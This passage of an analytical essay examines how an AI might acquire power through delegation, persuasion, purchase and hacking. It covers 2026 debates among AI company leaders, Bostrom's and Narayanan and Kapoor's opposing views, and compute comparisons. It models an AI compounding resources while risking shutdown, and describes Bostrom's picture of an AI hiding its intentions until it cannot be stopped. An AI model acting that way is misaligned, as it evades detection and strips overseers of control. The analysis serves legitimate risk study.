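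An AI without an owner has another problem, because it generally can't hold property or sign contracts in its own name. It would need a person or company to do this for it, and that partner could keep the money.

### Delegation

People can also hand decisions to an AI, which lets it use their resources without buying or stealing them. In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about how far this should go. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both argued for keeping humans in charge.

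Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, according to Newsweek. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Anthropic also said it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report. The dispute is evidence of what people in the industry will defend in public, but it provides little evidence of how much authority anyone has given to an AI.

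Amodei's distinction is clear for a single car journey but harder to apply to an organisation. An official who has to review 200 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. The official can reject any of them but will probably accept most without checking them independently. The AI then makes most of the decisions, even though no law or order has transferred any authority to it.

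An AI with limited compute could advise a government, because a few powerful people can delegate work to it using very little energy, but it could not become everyone's assistant. If 20 ministers each gave an AI ten tasks a day and asked it 20 short questions, the AI would use about 30 kilowatt-hours a day in total, roughly as much as an average American home. Bahi calculates that if a billion people did the same, they would need an average of about 63 gigawatts, close to the projected consumption of all the world's data centres in 2026.

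People who delegate a decision to an AI can usually take it back. They gradually lose that ability if they dismiss the staff who used to do the work, or if the AI becomes the only source of information about its own performance. People also have little reason to delegate to a small AI instead of a better-known system unless the small AI gives better advice.

### Bostrom against Narayanan and Kapoor

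In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argues that sufficient cognitive ability can be turned into almost any kind of power. He lists six skills that would help an AI do this: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. An AI that was far better than humans at one of these could use it to acquire others. It might earn money to buy compute, then use that to improve itself. Bostrom also points out that humans dominate other animals because of a modest advantage in their brains, although many animals are stronger.

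The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this step from ability to power in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They define power as the ability to change one's environment, and argue that humans owe most of theirs to accumulated technology and knowledge, since people today have far more power than hunter-gatherers did with much the same brain. They think society can let AI become very capable while limiting its power through measures such as access controls, monitoring and human approval. They put less trust in aligning an AI that is already powerful.

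The persuasion experiments partly support each side. Narayanan and Kapoor expected that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI has now beaten trained people at changing opinions and raising small donations, but the donors gave away only part of a £1 bonus, which is a very weak test of that prediction. The covert chatbot supports their broader distinction, because a system that could change minds in a direct conversation achieved little when people were free to talk about other things. Anthropic's revenue supports Bostrom's view that skill can be used to gain resources, though the company earned it openly, under laws and contracts that a government can enforce.

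Bostrom's argument becomes stronger if an AI can repeat the process without anyone stopping it. Suppose each step doubles the AI's resources but carries a 10 percent risk that someone detects the AI and shuts it down. If it starts with a thousandth of a rival's resources and the rival does not grow, it needs ten steps to catch up and completes them all about 35 percent of the time. If the risk is 30 percent per step, it succeeds less than 3 percent of the time. Bostrom imagines an AI skilled enough to keep the risk low by hiding its intentions until it no longer needs to. Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to keep the risk high, partly by using AI themselves.

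The 2026 experiments can't settle that disagreement. They tested particular skills, usually with the consent of everyone involved, and none followed an AI trying over months to turn one resource into another. The record on software repairs gives some reason to doubt that institutions will respond quickly, even after being told exactly where the problem is.

### Whether rivals with more compute could do the same

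A compute-rich rival can also use all five routes, but its extra compute helps more with some than others. It has a clear advantage in purchase because it already has something valuable to sell and can make larger commitments. It can also serve far more of the people who want to delegate.

In mass persuasion, a better model seems to help only a little. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment with nearly 77,000 people and 19 models, in which each tenfold increase in a model's computing power added about 1.6 percentage points of persuasion. By that estimate, a ninefold lead would add about 1.5 points. A rival with nine times as many chips could run nine times as many conversations, but it would still need enough willing participants. It could also use its chatbots to answer the smaller actor's arguments, which would reduce both sides' influence.

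For invention, most of the advantage comes from having the best model. Once GPT-6 Astra has solved 49 of 50 problems, more compute can solve only one more. Extra compute becomes valuable again when there are thousands of designs to test, or when the problems are hard enough that a better model still makes a difference.

More compute also helps a defender find flaws in its own software. But judging by the figures from Project Glasswing, the speed of repairs now depends more on people than on chips, so a ninefold lead in compute would not make repairs nine times as fast. A defender that fixed 990 of 1,000 flaws would still have ten left, and an attacker may need only one. This weakness should shrink if AI learns to write and test repairs reliably.

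A small actor therefore has its best chance where success depends on a few people or a single flaw, and where extra attempts by the larger rival add little. Even then, the small actor may depend on its rival for tools. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that when everyone can use the most persuasive models, power may go to the companies that supply them, because those companies decide what the models argue for. A supplier can also cut off a customer that has become a threat. An actor that runs a downloaded model on its own chips avoids that risk, but the two downloadable models in the physics test solved only 27 and 21 of the 50 problems.
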